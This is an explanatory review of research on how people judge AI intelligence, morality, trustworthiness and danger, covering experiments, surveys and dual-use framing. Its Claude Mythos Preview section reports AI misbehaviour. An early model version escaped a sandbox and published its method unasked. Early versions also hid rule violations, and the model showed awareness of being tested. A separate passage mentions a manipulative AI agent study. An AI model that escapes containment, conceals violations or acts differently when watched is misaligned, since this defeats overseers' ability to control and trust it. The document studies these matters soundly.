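The thesis is about what is possible, so it allows intelligence and good behaviour to go together in practice. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Some philosophers reject the thesis, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being motivated by it.

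If people infer good intentions from intelligence, news that a model has become more capable will also make it seem more benevolent, even if its aims have not changed.

### OmegaAI and Tom

Myers and Everett report that 3,895 people in the UK took part in the nine preregistered studies, four of which were pilots. In the five main studies, each participant read about either an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

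In Study 1a, participants read that experts had found OmegaAI or Tom to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and were asked to assume that the experts were right. In Study 1b, participants first rated an agent who was very low in one of these traits, then read that a breakthrough had raised that trait dramatically, and rated the agent again. For OmegaAI the breakthrough was in machine learning, and for Tom it was medical, such as a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent. Participants rated intelligence, morality, trustworthiness and danger from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

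Higher intelligence raised OmegaAI's average morality rating from 2.55 to 3.49 in Study 1a and from 2.43 to 3.54 in Study 1b. Tom's rose less, from 4.25 to 4.85 and from 3.99 to 4.22. People who read that OmegaAI was highly moral also thought it was more intelligent.

Myers and Everett call this a "moral illusion" of intelligence. The name is a little strong for these two studies. Participants saw the highly intelligent OmegaAI as less bad than an unintelligent AI, but they still scored it below the midpoint of 4 and thought it less moral than the average person.

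"Moral" could also refer to either competence or motivation. Moral competence is the ability to understand moral norms, predict which actions will have good or bad outcomes, and explain why something was right or wrong. Moral motivation is wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. An intelligent psychopath may have plenty of moral competence but very little moral motivation. It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent AI to be more morally competent, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect it to have better motives. Moral motivation, rather than competence, corresponds to perceived benevolence and integrity.

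Studies 2a, 2b and 3 measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. Participants were told that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. In Study 2b, participants who learned that OmegaAI had become much better at achieving its goals also judged it more motivated to act morally. Ratings of its moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51, and ratings of its moral competence rose from 2.22 to 4.73. Tom's moral motivation rating rose less, from 3.94 to 4.78.

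### Higher intelligence and perceived danger

The table shows how higher intelligence affected ratings of the AI in all nine studies. The last two columns give Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Study | Lower and higher intelligence | Danger rating | Effect on danger | Effect on trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
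| Pilot A | Experts say AI won't match humans, or will surpass them | 4.05 → 5.08 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Pilot B | OmegaAI fails at vaccine research, or excels at it | 4.39 → 4.07 | −0.22 | +1.13 |
| Pilot C | From about ChatGPT's level to superintelligence | 4.06 → 4.89 | +0.80 | −0.16 |
| Pilot D | The same, for an autonomous agent | 3.92 → 4.81 | +0.68 | +0.37 |
| 1a | Very low, or extremely high | 4.38 → 4.39 | 0.00 | +1.16 |
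| 1b | From very low to superhuman | 4.49 → 4.51 | +0.01 | +1.02 |
| 2a | Very low or extremely high ability to achieve goals | 4.60 → 4.49 | −0.08 | +1.32 |
| 2b | From very low to superhuman ability to achieve goals | 4.68 → 4.31 | −0.17 | +1.05 |
| 3 | As in 2b, but participants rated the change itself | +12.8 on a scale from −50 to +50 | +0.46 | +0.78 |

The values of *d* aren't fully comparable, because in Pilots C and D and Studies 1b and 2b the same people rated the AI twice, and Myers and Everett divided the average change in these people's ratings by the spread of the changes. The raw ratings are a better guide to the size of the effects.

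People judged a more intelligent AI more dangerous in four studies, less dangerous in two and about equally dangerous in three, but the evidence for the two decreases is weak. Myers and Everett report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference. In the four studies where perceived danger rose, the data favoured a difference by more than a million to 1. In the three where it hardly changed (Studies 1a, 1b and 2a), they favoured no difference by between 5 and 12 to 1. In the two where it fell (Pilot B and Study 2b), the data fit both about equally well. So higher intelligence either made the AI seem more dangerous or did not change how dangerous it seemed.

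Participants usually rated the more intelligent AI as more trustworthy, often by more than a standard deviation. (The article reports this increase in every study, but trustworthiness fell slightly in Pilot C.) Study 1a illustrates how this produces a mixed judgement. Participants rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI as much more trustworthy than the unintelligent one (4.29 versus 2.70), but about equally dangerous (4.39 versus 4.38).

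The affect heuristic alone doesn't easily explain this. If people rated trustworthiness and danger from one overall feeling, a change that made OmegaAI seem so much more trustworthy should also have made it seem clearly safer. However, the trust question asked only how trustworthy the AI would be, without separating competence from benevolence. Participants may have distrusted the unintelligent OmegaAI mainly because they expected it to make mistakes. If so, the rise in trustworthiness reflects perceived competence more than benevolence.

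### Why the danger results conflict

Studies 2b and 3 are the easiest to compare because participants read about the same kind of breakthrough, in which a very unintelligent AI became superintelligent. Both studies defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In Study 2b, people rated the AI's danger before and after the breakthrough, and the average fell slightly. In Study 3, they moved a slider to show how the breakthrough had changed the AI's danger, and the average rose. The form of the question is therefore the most likely reason for the difference. Asking directly how a breakthrough changes danger may make people think about what the AI could now do. When people give two separate ratings, the first may reflect something else, such as a belief that stupid machines are unsafe.

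Some participants in Study 3 may also have moved every slider upwards after reading about a dramatic improvement. If that fully explained the results, Tom's ratings should have risen about as much as OmegaAI's. His moral motivation rating did rise almost as much (12 points against 14), but his trustworthiness and danger ratings each rose by only about 4 points, compared with 18 and 13 for OmegaAI.

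Danger ratings rose in Pilots C and D but not in Studies 1b and 2b, and the two pairs differed in how intelligent the AI was at the start. The pilots started with something like ChatGPT, which people rated at about 4.0 for danger, while the later studies started with a very unintelligent AI, which people rated at about 4.6. Neither the form of the question nor the final level of intelligence can explain the different results, because all four used ratings before and after and ended with an AI of superhuman or "super" intelligence.

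This suggests that perceived danger may be lowest at a middling level of intelligence. A very stupid AI could hurt someone by mistake, and a superintelligent one could do harm on a huge scale. If so, moving from very low intelligence to very high would replace one danger with another and leave the total about the same. But participants rated the AI at the start of Pilot D nearly as unintelligent as the one in Study 1b (2.93 against 2.35), and still found it less dangerous. The question also changed, from whether the AI was likely to "present a danger to us" in the pilots to whether it would be "dangerous" in the later studies.

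Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence raises an AI's perceived danger by making it more able to do harm, but also lowers it by making the AI seem better motivated. A comparison across their studies fits this idea, because danger ratings rose only in the studies where intelligence improved moral ratings least. In Pilots A, C and D, higher intelligence raised the morality rating by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, and danger rose by 0.8 to 1.0. In Pilot B and Studies 1a and 1b, morality rose by 0.9 to 1.1 points, and danger stayed level or fell. In Studies 2a and 2b, moral motivation rose by 1.3 and 1.8 points, and danger fell by 0.1 and 0.4.

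That pattern comes from only eight studies, which differ in many other ways. A very low starting point may also have left more room for morality to rise. Study 3 doesn't fit the pattern, because moral motivation and danger both rose clearly.

Results for Tom support the idea that ability increases danger. His danger rating rose with his intelligence in all five main studies, although the rise in Study 1a, from 3.18 to 3.40, could easily be chance. The article says in places that intelligence reduced fear of humans, but the averages in its supplement show the opposite.

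### Higher morality lowered danger, but not to a low level

When studies described an AI as more moral, people always judged it more trustworthy. Perceived danger fell from 4.69 to 4.01 in Study 1a, and from 5.39 to 4.11 in Study 1b. In Pilots C and D, where the AI started at about ChatGPT's level, describing it as more moral didn't lower perceived danger.

Some reduction in perceived danger was almost certain in Studies 1a and 1b, because the definition of morality included caring about others and avoiding harm to them. The amount of danger that remained is more surprising. Participants in Study 1a who were told to assume that OmegaAI was extremely moral rated it 5.86 for morality, 4.68 for trustworthiness and 4.01 for danger. That danger rating is at the middle of the scale, about the same as the ordinary chatbot's in the pilots. They rated an extremely moral man, Tom, 1.98 for danger,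 near the bottom of the scale.

We would expect this if people think AI can cause harm even without bad aims, but participants weren't asked what kind of harm they had in mind. Some people may also have doubted that a machine could really be moral, or disliked the idea of one acting on its own moral views. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, by Myers and Everett, reports four further studies with 2,604 people. These found that people distrust AI advisers that reason in a utilitarian way, judging actions by their total consequences for everyone.

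In Study 3, people who expected a larger improvement in moral motivation expected a slightly smaller increase in danger. Among people who expected the same change in moral competence, each extra point of expected improvement in motivation went with a 0.36-point smaller expected increase in danger (*p* = 0.038). Expected changes in moral competence had no clear link with expected changes in danger. The motivation result resembles the survey result on benevolence and risk and has the same weakness, which is that the researchers didn't randomly assign people's beliefs about motivation.

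Researchers could learn more by varying intelligence and morality together, as Myers and Everett recommend. Participants would read about an AI that was high or low in each, giving four versions. If people fear only bad aims, higher intelligence should make only the immoral AI seem more dangerous. If they also fear misuse or scale, it should make both the moral and the immoral AI seem more dangerous. Asking separately about bad aims, misuse and scale would show which fears had changed.

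### Did the same people raise both ratings?

In Study 3, expected trustworthiness rose by 18 points on average and expected danger by 13. These averages don't show that any individual formed a mixed judgement, because the two increases may come from different people. If half the participants had raised only trustworthiness, by 36 points, and the other half had raised only danger, by about 26, the averages would be the same and nobody would have raised both.

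The spread of answers gives a rough idea of how many people raised both ratings. The standard deviations were 23 points for trustworthiness and 28 for danger. If the answers followed bell curves, about 78% of people raised trustworthiness and 68% raised danger, so at least 46% raised both. But the sliders stopped at 50, and many people may have left them at exactly zero, so the true figure could be much lower.

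Researchers can check this with the original answers. *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (Everett, 2026) lists a data file and a codebook for each of the nine studies. An analyst could count how many of the 187 people who rated OmegaAI in Study 3 moved both sliders clearly above zero, then compare that count with the number expected if the two answers were unrelated.

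The analyst should also calculate the correlation between the two changes, which can't be worked out from the averages. Adding ten points to everyone's answers for trustworthiness and danger would raise both averages without changing the correlation. A negative correlation would mean that people who gained more trust tended to see a smaller increase in danger, as prediction one implies, even though the breakthrough raised both on average. A positive correlation would fit prediction three. In Studies 1b and 2b, the same analysis would use each person's change between the first and second rating.

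Everett's record also shows that the team collected the data in 2023, when "comparable to ChatGPT" described a much less capable AI than it would today. The results may therefore not hold for current AI.

### Making a chatbot seem human

Participants in the OmegaAI studies only read about an AI. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a simulated chatbot for investment advice. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's picture (a computer or a man), name ("bot#156" or "David") and communication style (machine-like or human-like). Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

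The two measures of trust were cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's competence and credibility, and affective trust, which is a sense of its warmth and goodwill.

In the analysis, seeming human was linked to perceived risk in two opposite ways. People who rated the chatbot one point more human had about 0.22 points more cognitive trust in it, and each point of cognitive trust went with 0.32 points less perceived risk, for an indirect link of −0.07 (0.22 × −0.32). But among people with the same cognitive trust, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.15 points more perceived risk. Together, the two links add up to about +0.08, so people who rated the chatbot more human saw slightly more risk overall.

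The balance between the two links depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among those who thought they knew little, the reassuring indirect link through cognitive trust was stronger (−0.09), and the direct link was indistinguishable from zero. Among those who thought they knew a lot, the indirect link was −0.06 and the direct link was +0.16. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may read a warm tone as a sales tactic or a sign of less careful reasoning.

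Affective trust was linked to slightly higher perceived risk in one analysis and was not linked to it in another. Believing that an adviser means well apparently does little to make its investments seem safe, which makes sense because a well-meaning adviser can still lose money.

But these links don't show that making a chatbot seem human changes perceived risk. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's design, not how human each person found it. The design had no detectable effect on either kind of trust. The fully human-like version scored only 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the fully machine-like one. Even if the +0.08 link were entirely causal, that difference would raise perceived risk by only about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The direct link also disappeared when the researchers estimated all the relationships together in a structural equation model. The risk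 question was about an investment, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people thought the AI itself was dangerous.

### Showing people what an AI can do

Participants in the OmegaAI studies were told to assume the AI was intelligent, but users normally have to judge its intelligence from what they see. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two cues with 270 American Reddit users. An AI assistant appeared beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. It either only summarised the post or also tagged its topic and checked its facts, and each version came with or without an explanation of its output.

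People noticed that the assistant with three functions did more, but the extra functions had little effect on anything else. They had a small effect on perceived intelligence, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing many outcomes at once. They had no reliable effect on perceived ability, integrity or benevolence. Explaining the output may have made the assistant seem a little more benevolent, but that result also wasn't significant after the correction.

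People who thought the assistant was more intelligent also tended to think it was more benevolent, which fits Myers and Everett's findings. But adding functions didn't produce this belief. A stronger demonstration, such as an AI solving a problem that the user couldn't, might have a larger effect. The study had 270 participants, so it could also have missed small effects. Mao and colleagues didn't measure perceived danger.

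### Telling people about an AI's motives

Developers and legislators often call AI "trustworthy". Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested whether the word matters. They randomly assigned 478 people to read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Everyone then read three scenarios about AI that helps drivers plan journeys, park and steer. The scenarios differed between the two groups only in the label.

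People in the "trustworthy" group agreed more that automotive AI technologies "care about our well-being". Their odds of giving a higher answer on the five-point scale were about 1.6 times as high. They also thought the technology would be slightly easier to learn, but that result was borderline (*p* = 0.048), and one such result among eight questions could easily be chance. The label had no detectable effect on perceived ability, integrity, general trust or intention to use the technology. It also didn't change how much people blamed the AI in the scenarios.

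Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that the definition may have produced the main result. Under the definition, trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, and participants then had to say whether the technology cares. The label hardly changed agreement with a similar statement, that automotive AI can offer services in the user's best interest, so it may have affected how participants used the word "care" more than what they believed about motives. Dorsch and Deroy didn't ask about danger, so we don't know whether a "trustworthy" label makes people less cautious.

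People may generalise from one dishonest AI system to AI as a whole. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants dealt with a manipulative AI agent, and those whose interface pointed out its tactics judged its advice to be more biased. By the end of the study, after the researchers had explained the manipulation to everyone, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. But no group met an honest agent, so this result rests only on comparing participants' answers before and after.

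### Which cues move which judgement

Each arrow runs from a cue to the judgement it seems to change.

- Description of higher intelligence → higher trustworthiness. This is firm for imaginary AI, with a rise in eight of nine studies, but the researchers recruited only in the UK.
- Description of higher intelligence → higher moral motivation. This is fairly firm, with the same result in all three studies that measured it. Mao and colleagues' display of extra functions had no such effect on benevolence.
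- Description of higher intelligence → higher or unchanged danger. The evidence against a large fall is good, but what decides between a rise and no change is uncertain.
- Description of higher morality → higher trustworthiness. This is firm, with a rise in all four studies that tested it.
- Description of higher morality → lower danger. This is moderately firm when the AI starts out very immoral. Two pilots found no reduction for an AI at about ChatGPT's level.
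- Human-like design → slightly higher human-likeness, with no detectable change in trust. This comes from one large experiment.
- Perceived human-likeness → higher risk directly, and lower risk through cognitive trust. This is weak, because the evidence is correlational and the direct link depends on the method of analysis.
- More functions on display → a belief that the assistant does more things. This is firm, but the experiment found no reliable effect on trust.
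- The label "trustworthy" → more agreement that the AI cares. This is tentative, because the definition may have suggested the answer.
- Contact with a manipulative AI → lower trust in AI generally. This is plausible, but it needs a comparison with an honest AI.

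## Seeing one capability as both benefit and threat

In most of Myers and Everett's experiments, describing an AI as more intelligent made it seem more trustworthy but no less dangerous. This may be because people expect the same ability to do good or harm depending on who uses it. Arms control specialists call such a technology "dual use".

### From weapons control to chatbots

In security policy, dual use means that someone could misuse legitimate science or technology to develop prohibited weapons. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014), governments first tried to control equipment and materials. They restricted exports and put legal obligations on researchers who handled certain dangerous agents. In 2004 an influential US policy report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, shifted attention to research itself.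 A paper on how a virus spreads, for example, might help someone design either a vaccine or a weapon.

Whether a dual-use technology is good or bad depends on who uses it and for what. A program that finds security flaws in software helps a hospital's engineers repair them and helps a blackmailer exploit them.

Dual use is one reason a well-meaning AI can still be very hazardous. Suppose 100 million people use a well-meaning assistant, and one in 100,000 wants help with a serious crime. If the assistant refuses 95% of these 1,000 people, it still helps 50 criminals. With only 1,000 users, it would probably help none. The assistant's aims are the same in both cases, but the danger depends on how many people use it and what they want.

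This reasoning applies most directly to misuse, one of the five routes to serious harm. Dependence is different because nobody has to intend harm and the same person may both benefit and suffer, so asking who uses the AI doesn't separate the benefit from the harm.

Marris and colleagues argue that discussions of dual use often make misuse sound too easy. Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, skills that people learn through practice and can't get from a paper. A weapons programme also needs different teams for research, production and testing. These obstacles would still hinder someone who got only written advice from a chatbot. They matter less when the AI can do the work itself, as it increasingly can with software.

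### What Claude users hoped for and feared

Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users during one week in December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The users lived in 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. The interviewer asked them what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It also asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values.

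Claude then classified the transcripts, recording who had discussed each of five benefits and five matching harms. It also recorded whether they had seen the benefit or harm first-hand or only expected it:

| Benefit | Mentioned | Seen first-hand | Matching harm | Mentioned | Seen first-hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliability | 37% | 29% |
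| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% |
| Economic gain | 28% | 19% | Economic displacement | 18% | 4% |

Illusory productivity means that the time AI saves is then lost, for instance because people have to check its work or because employers expect more of them.

In all five pairs, people who named the benefit were 1.6 to 3.0 times as likely as interviewees overall to name the matching harm. The link was strongest for emotional support and dependence. About 36% of people who valued emotional support also raised dependence (inferred from the published figures), compared with 12% of all interviewees.

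Economic gain and displacement had the weakest correlation, +0.16 compared with an average of +0.25. Because it was still positive, people who mentioned gains were more likely than average to mention displacement, although Anthropic says the two groups "diverge" here. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) adds that people whose work AI had sped up the most were more concerned about losing jobs to it. Perhaps people who see AI do a task quickly find it easier to imagine an employer using it without them.

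Lawyers' experience shows how the same use of AI can bring both benefit and harm. Nearly half had encountered AI's unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of improved decision-making.

These positive links don't necessarily contradict the German survey in which Brauner and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI saw less benefit. Someone can mention both a benefit and a harm while rating one as much larger than the other.

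### Did the interview create the link?

Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes before concerns may have led people to dwell on tensions. But it argues that this would have produced roughly the same link in every pair, whereas the factors range from 1.6 to 3.0.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the factors depend on how common each answer is. Half the interviewees mentioned saving time, so people who complained of illusory productivity could be at most twice as likely as average to mention saving time. Emotional support and dependence were much rarer, so their factor could be much higher. Even if all five pairs had the same correlation of +0.25, the factors would range from about 1.5 to 2.6. The actual correlations, calculated from the published percentages, range from +0.16 for the economic pair to about +0.32 for the emotional one. So question order probably isn't the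 whole explanation, but it could explain much of the link.

The wording of the question about concerns is also a problem. It asks what would be contrary to the person's vision, so someone who has just wished for an AI to confide in will naturally think about what could go wrong with confiding in one. Talkative people would also strengthen the link between hopes and concerns, because they mention more of both.

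Anthropic also notes that some pairs of benefits and harms vary widely by occupation. Among tradespeople, 45% had experienced learning benefits and only 4% had witnessed cognitive atrophy, while 24% of teachers had witnessed it. Everyone had the same interview, so question order can't explain the difference. However, these percentages don't show whether the same individuals mention both the benefit and the harm.

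The paper's best argument is that people who were excited about getting emotional support from AI worried more about becoming dependent on it than about not getting it.

Anthropic could settle much of this by asking a random half of interviewees about their concerns first, and by comparing matching pairs of benefits and harms with mismatched ones, such as learning and job losses. If the mismatched pairs were linked just as strongly, talkativeness would explain the links better than any connection between a particular benefit and its harm.

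*What do you want from AI?*, an essay about the interviews, argues that people discover AI's downsides by using it. It cites figures from Anthropic's appendix, in which benefits and harms had an average correlation of +0.20 in first-hand accounts and only +0.07 in anticipated ones. These figures don't show that experience strengthens the link, because far fewer people anticipated a benefit than had already seen it, and correlations between rare answers tend to be small. Given the percentages in the table, both correlations are what we would expect if people who named a benefit were about twice as likely as average to name the matching harm.

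There are three other reasons for caution:

- The interviewees were all volunteers and active users. Leaving out people who see only harm in AI could make benefits and harms look more closely linked than they are among the public.
- Claude did the coding. It could have counted one ambiguous remark, such as a student's comment that she tells Claude things she can't tell her partner, as both support and dependence.
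- Anthropic was studying its own product. It designed the questions, defined the categories and chose which quotations to publish, although it did publish some very critical ones.

More importantly, the interviews covered benefits and harms, not trust and danger. A man who talks to a chatbot at 3am because his psychologist is unavailable may value its patience without believing it cares about him. He may also worry about relying on it too much without thinking it could cause serious harm.

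### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic judged one of its own models to be both unusually well-behaved and unusually risky. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company withheld the model from the public mainly because of its skill at hacking.

Mythos Preview could find previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write programs to exploit them. It was the first leading model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial system, and it couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment).

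Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser shows how closely benefit and threat are connected. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found crashes in Firefox that helped its maker, Mozilla, repair several flaws. Anthropic then gave the same crashes to Mythos Preview as a starting point for attacks on the unrepaired version, with some of its defences removed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview did so reliably.

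Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. This programme, Project Glasswing, included launch partners, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

Anthropic monitored three kinds of request:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, which almost never have an innocent purpose.
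- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which have some innocent purposes but could do great harm.
- Dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which are usually innocent.

In models for the general public, Anthropic planned to block the first kind of request and much of the second. For Mythos Preview, it limited access to users it had vetted instead of automatically blocking any of these requests, because it wanted those users to be able to do defensive work.

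Besides the danger of misuse, Anthropic assessed the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. A member of the public might call this something like good aims and honesty. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin". In tests, it helped with misuse less than half as often as Opus 4.6, and behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. Yet Anthropic thought it probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

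To explain how the model could be both trustworthy and dangerous, Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountaineering guide. A careful expert may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the expert for harder climbs in more remote places. Similarly, a more capable AI can do more damage when it misbehaves. It may also work in ways that users find hard to follow, and users may give it more freedom and watch it less because it is reliable.

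A new model can act recklessly less often than an old one and still have a higher expected harm. Suppose the old model does something reckless in 2 of every 10,000 tasks and the new one in only 1. If people give the new model three times as many tasks, and each reckless act does twice as much damage, the expected harm triples.

Anthropic based its concern on real incidents. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and seemed to try to hide it. Anthropic found no clear case of such concealment in the final version.

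Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating covers only misaligned actions by the model itself. It excludes misuse, honest mistakes, and the hacking risk that led Anthropic to restrict the model.

The guide comparison shows that good behaviour and danger can increase together, but it has limits. Climbers choose their guide and accept the risk, but a reckless AI could damage the computers of people who never agreed to use it. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic can tell how careful its model is. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, and the model might have behaved differently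 if it hadn't. A 24-hour safety review before staff began using the model widely also missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only in later use.

In its later report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic still described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model. But in a system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty in its assessment of risk after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

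The case shows that experts can consistently judge one system to be both well behaved and dangerous, but it doesn't show whether the public would separate the two in the same way.

### Does describing AI as dual-use change people's judgements?

The obvious experiment would give people one of three descriptions of the same AI: one covering only its benefits, one covering only its risks, and one explaining how a single capability produces both. If people base both judgements on one overall feeling, readers of the dual-use description should give middling ratings for both benefit and risk. If they judge the two separately, they should rate the benefit about as highly as the benefit-only group does and the risk about as highly as the risk-only group does. The researchers would also need to ask participants about the AI's aims.

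No experiment appears to have compared all three descriptions of an AI and measured both trust and perceived hazard. The few that come close are about other technologies or leave out one of the descriptions.

Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared positive and negative descriptions of factory robots that work alongside people. They gave 1,151 people in Germany a short, made-up newspaper article about safety, job security or workers' autonomy. For example, the positive safety article reported that serious injuries would fall by 30%, while the negative one reported that they would rise by 30%. All participants then rated such robots in general.

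The articles had small effects. On a scale from 0 to 100, average perceived safety was 61.4 after a positive article and 55.8 after a negative one, while perceived benefit fell from 64.8 after a positive article to 62.8 after a negative one. (The paper labels the safety figures "perceived risks", but they fit its conclusions only if higher numbers mean safer.) Perceived danger and benefit moved in opposite directions, as prediction one implies, but danger moved almost three times as far, which suggests that the two judgements are related but not the same. The researchers measured trust in robots only before people read the articles, so the experiment can't show whether the articles changed it.

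Brauner and colleagues also looked at how people weighed risk and benefit when judging the robots' overall value. They concluded that, after a negative article, benefits counted for less among people who saw more risk. However, their results table suggests that they reversed the sign of the risk coefficient but not the sign of its interaction with benefit. If so, benefits actually counted for more among people who saw more risk.

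Research on older technologies suggests that both the description and the intended use of a technology affect how people judge it. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* describes a phone survey in which people heard one of ten explanations of nanotechnology. Explanations that covered only risks or only benefits changed the balance of risks and benefits that people saw. In *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology*, the proposed application affected perceived benefit, perceived risk and trust, but the name used for the technology made little difference. People in that study apparently considered what the technology was for, as the idea of dual use recommends. But if the application changes trust as well as perceived risk, judgements of the two may be hard to separate in practice.

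Some experiments on AI have described only its risks. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports three survey experiments with Chinese internet users, each based on a different risk scenario. All three scenarios reduced acceptance of generative AI, though acceptance isn't the same as trust. Personal loss of property had the largest effect, followed by harm to social welfare, then technical and ethical conflicts.

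A dual-use description could increase both trust and perceived danger. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) cites research in which people found communicators who acknowledged risks more honest than those who mentioned only benefits. A company that described how criminals could misuse its AI might therefore seem more honest while making the AI seem more dangerous. But this would be trust in the company, which may not extend to the AI.

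### Does "dual use" excuse developers?

Calling a technology dual-use can make it sound like a neutral tool that becomes dangerous only in the wrong hands. Marris and colleagues criticise this view in biology, where the usual account contrasts well-meaning researchers with malicious outsiders. They draw on a comparison with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people do". Asking whether the gun or the person is responsible ignores that neither would have the same effect without the other.

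An AI company could use the idea in the same way. If it blames criminals for misusing its product, it draws attention away from its own decisions about what to train the model to do, how to test it and whom to sell it to. The idea can also serve as advertising, since a company that calls its model too good at hacking to release is telling customers how capable it is.

A harmful use can be both the user's fault and the developer's responsibility. A developer who knows that a capability has harmful uses has more reason to control access, watch for misuse and pay for damage. For example, Anthropic reduced the danger of misuse of Mythos Preview by choosing who could use the model, so the danger didn't depend only on the intentions of criminals.

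Anthropic reports that 47% of the 52,000 Americans it surveyed picked legal liability for AI companies as one of the best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, and 44% picked putting safety before growth.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because an AI can do harm that no user intended. The model that posted its escape method online, for example, had no malicious user. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that policymakers should consider not only how Mythos could be misused, but also what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits.

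A neutral tool has no aims, so anyone who believes that an AI means well already thinks of it as more than a tool. To be consistent, they have to consider that danger could come from what the AI does on its own as well as from its users.

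## What people who hold both views want from oversight

People who think an AI means well but could do serious harm have a reason to leave it alone and a reason to control it. They might want strict rules, light rules or something more specific, such as limits on who can use it. Pollsters don't seem to have surveyed this group separately, so the evidence comes from polls of the general public and from a few studies that use trust, perceived risk or both to predict support for regulation.

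### Trust in the AI, its developer and its regulator

Whether trust makes people want fewer rules should depend on whom or what they trust:

- Trust in the AI itself should reduce support for rules, because a reliable and well-meaning system seems to need less watching. The reduction should be small among people who mainly fear misuse or job losses, which good intentions don't prevent.
- Trust in the developer should also reduce support. People who expect a company to test its products properly may see no need for the government to make it do so.
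- Trust in the regulator should increase support, because rules do little good unless someone competent enforces them. But it could also make people complacent, if they assume that the authorities already have AI under control.

These effects could cancel out in a survey that asks only about "trust in AI".

Americans have little trust in either developers or regulators. When Anthropic (2026) asked people whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, only 15% trusted AI companies and 20% the federal government, but 43% trusted independent experts. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people surveyed in Europe and the US were wary of AI and trusted the executives promoting it even less. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 39% of US adults trust neither main political party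 to handle AI well.

Only 20% of Anthropic's respondents trusted the federal government with decisions about AI, but 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating it. At least 51% therefore wanted government involvement without having that trust. They may think a mediocre regulator is better than none, or expect the government to bring in the independent experts they do trust.

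### What the public asks for

Three recent US polls asked about danger, pace or rules:

| Poll and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, national poll of adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Same poll | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
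| Same poll | Which is more concerning: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents harming it | 52% humans, 33% AI agents |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | The three best ways to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest | 47% legal liability, 44% safety before growth, 29% independent watchdogs, 27% slowing down |

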